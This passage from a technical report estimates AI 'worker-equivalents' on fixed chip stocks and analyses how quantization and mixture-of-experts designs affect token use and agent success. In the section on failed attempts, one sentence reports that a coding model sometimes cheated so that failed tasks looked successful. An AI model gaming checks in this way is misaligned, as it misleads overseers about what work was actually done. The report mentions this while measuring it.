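Long agent tasks resemble the right-hand columns more than the left. Dividing the lowest input total in *RecreationWorld* by the highest number of turns still gives 31,000 input tokens per turn. But the last column is too pessimistic for agents, because racks that keep the cache between turns might produce a few times as much. If they produce three times as much, they could supply 16 to 160 million worker-equivalents, which is probably a fairer range for agents than either column alone.

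The brain method gives a similar answer for these racks. At 65% of their rated speed, they perform about 2.7 × 10²² operations a second, enough for 27 million brains working continuously or 82 million people working eight-hour days. The brain method looked far too low for OpenAI partly because Epoch AI's token total probably included input. In the baseline, the racks also process 25 or more input tokens for each output token, so each worker-equivalent takes much more computation.

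Reported use at Meta gives some reason to doubt the larger numbers. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates from this that each used about 1 million output tokens a day. By the task method, Meta's AI systems were doing the work of about 10,000 to 100,000 people. The upper figure would mean that AI did more work than the whole staff. It seems more likely that many of the tokens went on failed attempts, repeated work or jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do.

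### Moving training chips to inference

The one-off 2.3-fold gain from moving all of OpenAI's chips to inference would raise Epoch AI's estimate from 7 million workers to 16 million.

The size of the gain depends on what counts as inference. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 33% of its computing power to serve customers. Another 20% generated synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Generating it is inference, even though its purpose is training. If only serving customers counts as labour, moving the rest of the computing power to labour would triple the number of workers. If synthetic data, monitoring and the small amount of automated research also count, the existing share is 56% and the gain is only 1.8-fold.

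The baseline for the racks already includes this gain because it assumes that every rack serves tokens all day, so multiplying it by 2.3 would count the same chips twice. If only 44% of the racks served inference, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's chips, the figure for 25,000-token inputs would fall from 65–650 million to 29–285 million.

### What a worker-equivalent leaves out

The conversion covers only tasks that the AI can complete. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

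Failed attempts use up tokens. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, the task takes two attempts on average, which doubles the tokens per completed task. Retrying until a task is done also requires a way to recognise success. Benchmarks have automatic tests for this, but even those can be fooled. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes cheated in ways that made a failed attempt look successful. If METR had accepted those attempts, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. In ordinary workplaces, success is often harder to judge, and agents do worse than on benchmarks. METR notes that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

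Checking the work takes human time. METR estimates that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail likely takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. At that rate, one person could supervise at most ten worker-equivalents. The baseline's 65 million worker-equivalents would need at least 6.5 million full-time reviewers, and its 650 million would need at least 65 million. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineers in the world at about 30 million. Work that needs only a quick check would require fewer reviewers.

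Finally, a worker-equivalent may take much longer than a day to finish a day's work. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI's supply model allows, a day's work takes a little over six hours if it requires 0.8 million tokens and more than two and a half days if it requires 8 million. In the second case, a single stream of text running around the clock does less than half the work of one person.

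## Quantization: storing and computing with fewer bits

The baseline of 65 million to 650 million worker-equivalents already depends on quantization, because in Epoch AI's supply model the racks store Kimi K2.6's weights and calculate in 4 bits. Most developers have trained their models in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. If the racks ran Kimi K2.6 in BF16, they would read four times as many bytes and calculate at about a quarter of the speed, so the baseline would fall to roughly a quarter of its size. Further gains from quantization depend on how much it reduces the model's quality and which formats the installed chips support.

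### Rounding a handful of weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. With 4 bits, the list can have 16 entries, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Most weights are small fractions, so the chip multiplies these whole numbers by a scale to get approximate weights. A group of weights shares one scale, which software usually sets so that the largest weight in the group falls at the end of the list.

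The largest of the six weights in the table is 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 7 gives a scale of 0.1, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. In the last three columns, 2.80 replaces 0.70.

| Weight | Stored as | Restored | Error | Stored as, with outlier | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| −0.53 | −5 | −0.50 | +0.03 | −1 | −0.40 | +0.13 |
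| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.09 |
| −0.08 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| 0.27 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.03 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.13 |
| 0.70 (outlier: 2.80) | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 7 | 2.80 | 0 |

The outlier raises the scale to 0.4, which increases the average error of the other five weights fivefold, from 0.022 to 0.11. Two of those weights round to zero.

Smaller groups limit the damage because an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other weights, but each group needs its own scale. In MXFP4, an industry-standard format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, so the average is 4.5 bits. Both formats space their values unevenly (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign), so they are more precise near zero, where most weights lie. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*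 (2025), by researchers at Tencent and three universities, found that this layout is the best floating-point layout for 4 bits. In its 366 training runs, the harm from low precision grew with the logarithm of the group size. By that rule, reducing the group size from 32 to 16 removes a fifth of the harm.

### What to round, and when

Weights are the easiest numbers to quantize because they don't change after training, so software can spend hours looking for a good rounding. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next, depend on the input, so the chip has to round them as it runs. Operators can also quantize the context cache, which matters most when contexts are long. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that training often failed when activations or the cache had 3 bits or fewer, but 3-bit weights didn't cause this problem.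 Part of the difference may be because they used coarser scales for activations than for weights.

Quantizing only the weights saves memory and memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Chips multiply numbers of the same format, so a chip has to expand a 4-bit weight to 16 bits before multiplying it by a 16-bit activation.

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, which takes little compute and needs only the weights and some sample text. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights whenever the model makes a prediction throughout training, but applies the small updates to a precise copy, so the model can learn weights that still work after rounding. Low-precision training also does the training arithmetic in few bits, which makes training more efficient as well as inference.

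### Reducing the damage

GPTQ, a post-training method from 2022, adjusts some weights to offset the rounding errors in others. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by 0.34 each and adds the results, and the inputs are nearly always equal. If both weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.68. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.38 to 0.4. The weights now add up to 0.7, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. GPTQ uses sample text to measure which inputs vary together.

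AWQ protects the weights whose inputs are usually large, because small errors in these weights do the most harm. It identifies these inputs from sample text, multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor. This doesn't change the product of weight and input, but a factor of two halves the effect of the rounding error, as long as the enlarged weights don't force a coarser scale on their group.

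Rotations spread outliers over the whole group. The software multiplies weights and inputs by matching matrices whose effects cancel, so the layer's output stays the same. The usual choice, a Hadamard matrix, adds and subtracts the numbers in different combinations. It turns the group 8, 1, −1, 0 into 4, 3, 5, 4, which lowers the largest value from 8 to 5 and allows a finer shared scale. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied rotations during quantization-aware training and found that the number of values with unusually large rounding errors fell about fourfold.

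In a trellis code, the value of a weight depends on its own bits and on those of the weights before it, so a weight stored in 2 bits can take more than four values. A search picks the sequence of bits with the smallest total error. According to *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), trellis codes come within about 10% of the smallest possible error at 2 bits per weight if the weights follow a bell curve, and rotating the weights brings their distribution close to that shape. While developing a 3-bit version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, Kim switched from a GPTQ-based method to trellis codes. The gap between the quantized model's predictions and the original's shrank by a factor of 3.2.

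### What fewer bits buy on installed chips

Any chip can store weights in 4 bits and expand them before use, but only some can calculate in 4 bits. Blackwell chips such as the GB200 can multiply numbers directly in the 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4. The H100, from the previous generation, cannot calculate in fewer than 8 bits.

For memory-bound work, this makes no difference. In BF16, the weights of Llama-3-70B take up 140 gigabytes and need two H100s, which together can read 6.7 trillion bytes a second. At 4.5 bits per weight, they take up 39 gigabytes. For one user with a short context, the time to read the weights falls from 21 milliseconds per token to 5.9, so the model generates tokens 3.6 times as fast.

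With many users the gain can be larger, because smaller weights leave more memory for caches. The two chips have 20 gigabytes to spare with BF16 weights, enough for seven users with 8,000 tokens of context each, and 121 gigabytes with 4.5-bit weights, enough for 46. In both cases the chips read almost all of their memory at every step, which takes about 24 milliseconds. Making the weights 3.6 times smaller therefore raises output 6.5-fold, from about 300 tokens a second to 1,900. The arithmetic for 46 users takes only about 3 milliseconds, so the work is still memory-bound, and storing the caches in 8 bits would roughly double output again.

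Long contexts reduce the benefit of quantizing the weights. For one user with 128,000 tokens of context, the chips must read a 42-gigabyte cache as well as the weights, so shrinking them reduces the total only from 182 gigabytes to 81.

Real gains are smaller than these ceilings. Shrinking Qwen3.8-27B from 10.1 gigabytes at 3 bits to 6.8 gigabytes at 2 bits would make it 49% faster for a single user if speed depended only on file size. Kim measured an increase of 26%, from 89 tokens a second to 112.

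For compute-bound work such as prefill, the speedup from quantization depends on the chip's generation. Storing only the weights in 4 bits doesn't speed up this work on an H100, and may slow it slightly because the chip has to expand them. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak speed compared with 16 bits. On a GB200, rounding both to 4 bits quadruples it. A GB200 rack needs 0.71 milliseconds to process 8,000 input tokens with Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, and would need about 2.8 milliseconds at 16 bits.

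| Largest gain over 16 bits | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-bound, one user, 4.5-bit weights | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Compute-bound, 4-bit weights only | none | none |
| Compute-bound, weights and activations | 2× (8 bits) | 4× (4 bits) |

Measured gains are lower here too. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, assume that 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as BF16, based on Nvidia's figures. Panferov and colleagues wrote 4-bit integer software for the RTX 4090, a consumer chip. Single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast as in BF16, but prefill for a whole 800-million-parameter model ran only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

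A freeze on new chips would also fix the lowest precision at which the stock can calculate. Suppose engineers compressed Kimi K2.6 from 4 bits to 3. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack, the memory time for a batch of B complete requests, each with 1,000 output tokens, would fall from 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to about 652 + 0.5B, but the arithmetic would still take 1.5B milliseconds. The rack would reach its maximum output with about 650 users instead of 870, and each would get faster responses, but that maximum would still be 667,000 tokens a second.

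### Why heavily trained models lose more

Kumar and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that 4 bits would remain good enough. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and measured their loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. When they quantized the weights of BF16 models with GPTQ, the loss increased according to this formula:

**added loss = C × (D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)**

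N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the bits per weight after quantization and C a constant. With these fitted values, each bit removed multiplies the added loss by about 5.4. Training on ten times as much data multiplies it by 3.2, about the same as removing 0.7 of a bit. The added loss may grow with training data because longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it.

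Past some amount of data, further training makes the quantized model worse even though the original keeps improving. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data, but for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect became noticeable at about 5 bits. Developers often train small models that long so that serving them takes less computation. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. The finding suggests that using small models and using few bits, which both save chip time, partly work against each other.

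For models trained in low precision from the start, Kumar and colleagues treated rounding as a loss of parameters. A model with P bits for weights, activations and cache behaves like a 16-bit model with fewer parameters:

**effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

Here γ is a fitted constant that measures sensitivity to rounding. When training compute was assumed to be proportional to the number of bits, the best precision was 7 to 8 bits, regardless of how much compute was available. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. The largest models in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether higher loss made the models worse at tasks.

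### Better training methods

The 7-to-8-bit optimum depends on the training method. Panferov and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 800 million parameters using rotations and a rule that ignores updates based on badly rounded values. They fitted the number of effective parameters separately for each precision. The last column of the table uses their results to compare models of the same total size in bits.

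| Bits for weights and activations | Effective parameters per parameter | Effective parameters for the same total bits (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

By these figures, 4-bit precision works best, and a 4-bit model with 100 billion parameters is about as good as a 16-bit model with 70 billion. At equal quality, going from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts the memory needed for the weights by a factor of 2.8 rather than 4, because the 4-bit model needs more parameters.

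*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* puts the best precision between 4 and 8 bits over a very wide range of training budgets. It also reports that in low-precision training, data beyond a certain limit makes the model worse. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it estimates this limit at 0.4 trillion tokens in 4-bit training, 27 trillion in 8-bit and 1,730 trillion in BF16. The limit is higher for larger models and when fewer values share each scaling factor.

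Kim and colleagues argue that some of the damage remains no matter how large the model or the dataset is. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25 but the list contains only whole numbers, so the best available choice is 0. While the rounded weight is 0, every update raises the precise copy, until the copy passes 0.5 and the rounded weight becomes 1. The next update pushes the copy back down. In their example, the rounded weight spends a quarter of its time at 1, however long training lasts. When Kim and colleagues removed the term for this kind of error from their formula, the squared error of its predictions tripled.

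If such an error persists, it matters more in large training runs, where the other sources of loss have shrunk, so the best precision rises with the compute budget. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 4-bit training runs three times as fast as BF16, it is the more efficient way to reach a given quality only in small runs. From about 5 × 10²² operations, 8-bit training is always more efficient. Davidson estimated that training GPT-4 took 600 times that many operations. But the largest run by Kim and colleagues, with 910 million parameters and 35.8 billion tokens, took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the threshold is extrapolated far beyond their data.

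Much larger tests have since shown that 4-bit training can work if some layers stay in higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens each. They kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. With their best recipe, the final training loss was a little under 1.2% higher than in BF16 for the first model and 0.81% higher for the second. When they quantized every layer, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens.

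Agrusa and colleagues also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Most experiments behind the scaling laws were shorter than that, so they could have missed late failures. It is unclear how much a 1% higher loss matters in practice, because Agrusa and colleagues compared their 4-bit models' task scores only with each other.

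### The practical optimum

A model can be served in 4 bits without being trained that way from the start, and developers already release 4-bit models. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use MXFP4, according to an August 2025 article cited in *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026), which compares that format with NVFP4. Nvidia has published an NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B, and Kim reports that it performs about as well as the original on long agent tasks.

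For large training runs, 8 bits currently looks safer, though 4 bits works if some layers stay in higher precision. For serving, the practical optimum is about 4 bits per weight. Blackwell chips can also do the arithmetic at 4 bits, while H100s need at least 8. Kim's 2.5-bit and 3-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B matched the original on the agent tasks tested, so the optimum for memory-bound work may fall below 4 bits. Using fewer bits would help most on chips that have little memory or serve few users at once.

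On a fixed stock of chips, how much more output quantization can add depends on the precision operators already use. The baseline estimate assumes 4-bit weights and arithmetic on GB200 and GB300 racks, so it leaves no further gain in their maximum output for short requests. Older chips that still serve models in BF16 could increase decode output several-fold and prefill output up to twofold. Two H100s running Llama-3-70B with 8-bit weights have room for 34 users with 8,000 tokens of context each. Reducing the weights to 4.5 bits would make room for 46 users and raise decode output by about 35%, but would not increase prefill output.

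## What quantization costs on reasoning and long agent tasks

Serving a model at 4 bits per weight is a good choice judged by benchmark scores and tokens per second. But doubling a chip's tokens per second doubles the number of workers it can run only if a day's work still takes the same number of tokens and succeeds as often. Several experiments have tested whether quantization changes either, and some found losses that didn't show in the final score.

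### More tokens for the same answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this text usually makes up most of its output. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measures how much quantizing a finished model's weights lengthens this text. It uses six benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning, with 100 questions from each except the hardest mathematics test, which has only 30. The table gives average accuracy and token inflation for two of the models tested. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, and HQQ is a quantization method that needs no sample text.

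| Weights | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B token inflation | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B token inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 61.2% | 42.5% | 75.6% | 43.0% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2% | 8.2% | 74.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6% | 12.0% | 74.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 70.7% | 6.0% | 77.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7% | 276.1% | 68.4% | 32.8% |
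| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 19.0% |
| 3 bits, HQQ | 55.4% | 292.1% | 64.4% | 60.1% |

Across AWQ, GPTQ and HQQ, 4-bit quantization increases token use by an average of about 9% for Qwen3-4B and 7% for Qwen3-30B. At 3 bits, the increases are 206% and 37%. Accuracy alone is a poor indicator of this increase in the larger model. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Qwen3-30B scored almost exactly the same as the original model but used 19% more tokens.

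The figures near 300% come mostly from programming. Quantizing Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with AWQ raised the average length of its reasoning on a set of basic Python problems from 4,700 tokens to 49,600 and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 41%. The quantized model probably got stuck repeating itself on many of the problems, and no sensible operator would use it.

Even a much smaller increase in token count can cancel the speed gain from quantization. Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete a set of reasoning puzzles at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though 4-bit weights let it generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. GPTQ increased the number of tokens generated on those puzzles by 27.8%, which is enough to cancel a speed-up of 1.28 times.

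On the Python problems, the 3-bit models wrote more reasoning steps than the originals, and more of the steps repeated earlier ones. Lian and colleagues also found that length increased more on questions the 16-bit model had answered correctly than on those it got wrong. They infer that a quantized model needs extra steps to reach an answer that the original reaches directly. Chance could produce part of this pattern, because a model's correct answers tend to come from its shorter attempts, so any second attempt at the same question would be longer on average. Chance could not explain why average length rises across all the questions.

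Two other studies suggest that careful 4-bit quantization of the weights does little harm. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that reasoning stayed close to its original length with 4-bit weights, but grew by 32% on one dataset with GPTQ at 3 bits. It also found evidence that the extra reasoning itself causes mistakes, since discouraging words that mark overthinking reduced such errors, while discouraging random words did not. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B three times on each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and found that reasoning grew by only 2–3%. Lengths varied by about 19% between runs of the same model, so Lian and colleagues' results for single benchmarks, which rest on one attempt at each of 100 questions or fewer, are uncertain by at least a few percentage points. School mathematics is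 also among the easiest of their benchmarks, and they found similarly small increases on it for most 4-bit methods.

Some of the inflation is avoidable. When Lian and colleagues switched GPTQ's sample text from Wikipedia articles to worked mathematics, the 3-bit Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and its reasoning shrank from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. Their main results already include this improvement. Quantization-aware training did better, with 68% accuracy and 9,500 tokens, against 73% and 8,500 for the unquantized model. Asking the model to be brief was unreliable. An instruction not to restate earlier steps cut the 4-bit model's tokens on the Python problems by 30%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

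### The same score by a different route

An agent can make more mistakes and still finish its task if it has a chance to recover from them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer by calling software tools that look up or change records. The study ran about 456 conversations at each precision for each of ten combinations of model and business (telecoms or retail). Quantizing the weights to 4 bits produced no statistically significant change in the final score in any combination.

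For Gemma-4-31B in telecoms, the score fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that were to tools it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Almost all of these were real tools that belonged to the customer, such as the switch for a phone's airplane mode. The agent also made 29% more calls per conversation, so wrong-tool calls grew 2.5-fold, from 649 to 1,646. Only three of the 1,646 were to tools that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called.

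Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization made existing mistakes more frequent and created almost no new ones. Their explanation is that rounding slightly disturbs the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, which changes the choice only where the top two scores are close, and that the original model already sometimes went wrong in those places. They did not record these scores, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

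The final score stayed level because τ²-bench lets an agent make ten failed calls before it ends the conversation. After at least one failed call, each version still completed the task 55% of the time. When Jang and colleagues rescored the recorded conversations with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. An agent whose errors are hard to undo, such as one that sends payments, may have room for even fewer failed calls.

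Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, and in the second they rose from 0.26% of calls to 1.21%. Neither the newer Qwen-3.6 models nor any model at 8 bits showed a significant change. When the software listed the available tools again after each failed call, the 4-bit Gemma's wrong-tool calls fell to 2.9% and its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit version scored without the list.

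Quantization can similarly change how programming agents reach a solution. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them test their programs before submitting a final answer. The 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any tests and 10 after testing. With 4-bit AWQ, those numbers were 0 and 25. The total hardly changed, but the quantized model relied on test feedback for every problem it solved, so it might have done much worse on work it couldn't test.

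AWQ changed how another of the models, Devstral, failed. Crashes fell from 53 to 37 per round of 115 problems, while wrong answers rose from 45 to 51 and timeouts from 7 to 10. Wrong answers are harder to notice than crashes because someone has to check the output to find them, so this shift could increase the human review that AI workers need.

Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of their eight comparisons, but the models solved so few problems that the study could easily have missed a loss that matters. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 48 of 345 attempts at 16 bits and 37 with AWQ, almost a quarter fewer. That difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but a true loss of that size would cancel much of the benefit of quantization.

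### Long tasks at 3 bits and below

An older paper, *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), was more pessimistic about 4-bit agents. It reported that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1–3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10–15% on "real-world applications", a group of 270 test environments made up of simulated science experiments, text games, planning puzzles and multi-step tool use. The models tested in these environments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Dong and colleagues chose the rounding using short samples of general text, which Lian and colleagues later found to be a poor choice for reasoning models. The result gives reason to suspect that tool-use scores can miss damage on longer tasks, but it is weak evidence of how large the damage would be in a current model with ten or a hundred times as many parameters.

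The best evidence on long tasks comes from DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering problems that each take an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. Kim collected published results for compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B and found that every version at or below 3 bits per weight solved at most 72% as many problems as the original. One 3-bit version solved only 63% as many, although it had scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, less than a point below the original.

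Kim's own method, NariQ, did much better. It sets the rounding using recordings of the original model working as an agent, and counts only errors in the tokens the model wrote, not in the files and tool outputs it read. The table shows Kim's results on DeepSWE and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Bits per weight | DeepSWE problems solved | Terminal Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 62.6 |
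| 3.0 | 47 | 63.8 |
| 2.5 | 46 | 60.2 |
| 2.0 | 33 | 52.4 |

By these figures, 2.5 bits is enough for long agent tasks and 2 bits is not. The comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. Kim took the results for those methods from the software company Unsloth, which ran the agent with a different program and made at least three attempts per problem, while Kim made one. Dividing each result by the original model's score on the same set-up removes only part of this difference. Kim also works for Nari Labs, which publishes the NariQ files, so an independent test of all the methods on the same set-up would be better evidence than either set of results.

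These results come from a single model and small samples. On DeepSWE's finer score, which gives credit for each new test a program passes, the 2.5-bit version scored 1.5 points higher than the original, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The true effect could still be a loss of more than 5 points.

### The corrected worker multiplier

Token inflation and extra failed attempts both raise the number of tokens spent per completed task. If failures are random and an operator can recognise them, compression changes the number of workers by this factor:

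**worker multiplier = speed-up × relative success ÷ (1 + token inflation)**

The speed-up is tokens per second after compression divided by tokens per second before it, on the same chips. Relative success is the compressed model's success rate divided by the original's. Compression adds workers if the result is above 1.

Quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, Qwen3-30B kept 99.7% of its accuracy and used 3.7% more tokens. Lian and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.4 for 4-bit weights in batches of up to 16 requests. If the speed-up is 1.3, the number of workers the chips can run grows by a factor of 1.3 × 0.997 ÷ 1.037, or 1.25. An operator with enough chips for 1,000 workers could then run 1,250, compared with the 1,300 implied by the speed-up alone.

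Reducing Kim's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B to 2 bits has the opposite effect. With 64,000 tokens of context, the 2-bit version generates 85 tokens a second instead of 71 (1.20 times as many), but solves 33 DeepSWE problems instead of 47 (0.70 times as many). If both versions use the same number of tokens per attempt, the multiplier is 1.20 × 0.70, or 0.84. The operator then loses 160 of every 1,000 workers, and would lose more if the 2-bit version used more tokens per attempt.

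| Model and change | Speed-up | Relative success | Token inflation | Worker multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 16 to 4 bits (GPTQ), reasoning | 1.3 | 0.997 | 3.7% | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16 to 4 bits (GPTQ), tool use | 1.3 | 0.98 | 13.3% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16 to 3 bits (AWQ), reasoning | 5.3 | 0.63 | 276% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 3 to 2.5 bits (NariQ), software | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0 (assumed) | 1.06 |
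| Qwen3.8-27B, 3 to 2 bits (NariQ), software | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0 (assumed) | 0.84 |

The second row uses Lian and colleagues' separate test of tasks with several rounds of tool calls, in which the 4-bit Qwen3-4B made almost the same number of calls as the original but reasoned for longer. The third row is calculated as if speed rises by the full ratio of 16 bits to 3. Real systems don't reach that speedup, and even with it, compression reduces the number of workers.

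The formula overestimates throughput when longer answers also take up more memory. In a test of Qwen3-30B on an H100 with 64 requests in the batch, Lian and colleagues found that making the reasoning 10% longer cut the number of requests completed per second by about 15%, from 0.055 to 0.047. Dividing by 1.1 would predict a cut of only 9%. Each request kept its cache in memory for longer, which left less room for others.

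Relative success also depends on how many mistakes the job allows. For Gemma-4-31B in telecoms, it is 0.98 with the usual limit of ten failed calls. With a limit of two, success rates fall to roughly 57% at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, so relative success is about 0.7. Retrying doesn't help if a compressed model fails the same tasks every time, and the multiplier doesn't measure this loss of task coverage.

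Quantization can slow an agent down. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran five pairs of original and quantized models on ten software-security tasks, three times each. The quantized versions solved about as many tasks and used no more tokens overall. A 27-billion-parameter model with all its weights active finished in half the time at 4 bits, but a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model took 1.58 times as long as its 16-bit original. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the delay to expanding the 4-bit weights before each multiplication. Elapsed time already reflects the number of tokens, so dividing relative success by relative time gives multipliers of about 2.1 for the first model (19 runs solved when quantized, against 18 for the original) and 0.7 for the second (15 against 14). These figures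 are for one agent on one chip, and a busy server could give different results.

4-bit weights alone do not speed up compute-bound work on an H100. For that work, the GPTQ figures for Qwen3-30B give a multiplier of 0.96, so quantization would slightly reduce the number of workers.

GB200 and GB300 racks avoid this problem by rounding the activations to 4 bits too, but models then use somewhat more tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found that reasoning consistently grew longer when weights, activations and cache were all 4-bit, especially in small models. If this added 10% to the tokens per worker-day without reducing success, the baseline of 65 million to 650 million worker-equivalents would fall to between 59 million and 590 million. This reduction is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in how many tokens a day's work takes.

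## Mixture-of-experts: using part of the model for each token

Quantization saves chip time by making every weight faster to fetch and multiply, while a mixture-of-experts model saves it by leaving most of its weights out of the calculation for each token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991. In the first versions, every sub-network, or expert, worked on every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only a few experts for each input, which allowed designers to enlarge a model without adding much computation per token.

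### One token's path through Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. All but one of its 93 layers contain 896 experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes what happens when a token reaches one of these layers as a list of 7,168 numbers:

1. The router, a small matrix of weights, turns the list into 896 scores, one for each expert.
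2. The router adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer rescales the 16 uncorrected scores so that they add up to 1.
4. Another matrix compresses the token's list to 3,584 numbers, and each chosen expert processes the compressed list.
5. The layer adds up the 16 results in proportion to their scores and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. It then adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

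The compression in step 4 comes from a design called *LatentMoE* (2026). Halving the length of the list halves the size of each expert, so a model can have twice as many experts, and use twice as many per token, with the same amount of memory and computation.

Each of the 896 experts consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million weights. Over 92 layers, the experts add up to 2.72 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. The 16 experts that a token uses in each layer add up to only 49 billion. Every token also uses another 55 billion weights, mainly for attention and the shared experts. With E experts in a layer and k used per token, the number of active parameters is:

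**active parameters = parameters every token uses + (k ÷ E) × parameters in the routed experts**

For Kimi K3, this gives 55 billion + 49 billion = 104 billion weights per token. Processing a token therefore takes about 208 billion operations, 27 times fewer than if the model used all 2.8 trillion weights.

### What a batch has to read

The chips still have to store all the weights, because the next token may need any of them. At 4.25 bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 19 H100s.

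A batch also touches many more experts than a single token does. The chance that a token doesn't use a particular expert is 1 − k/E, so the chance that none of B tokens uses it is (1 − k/E)^B. The expected share of experts that the chips must read is therefore:

**share read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B**

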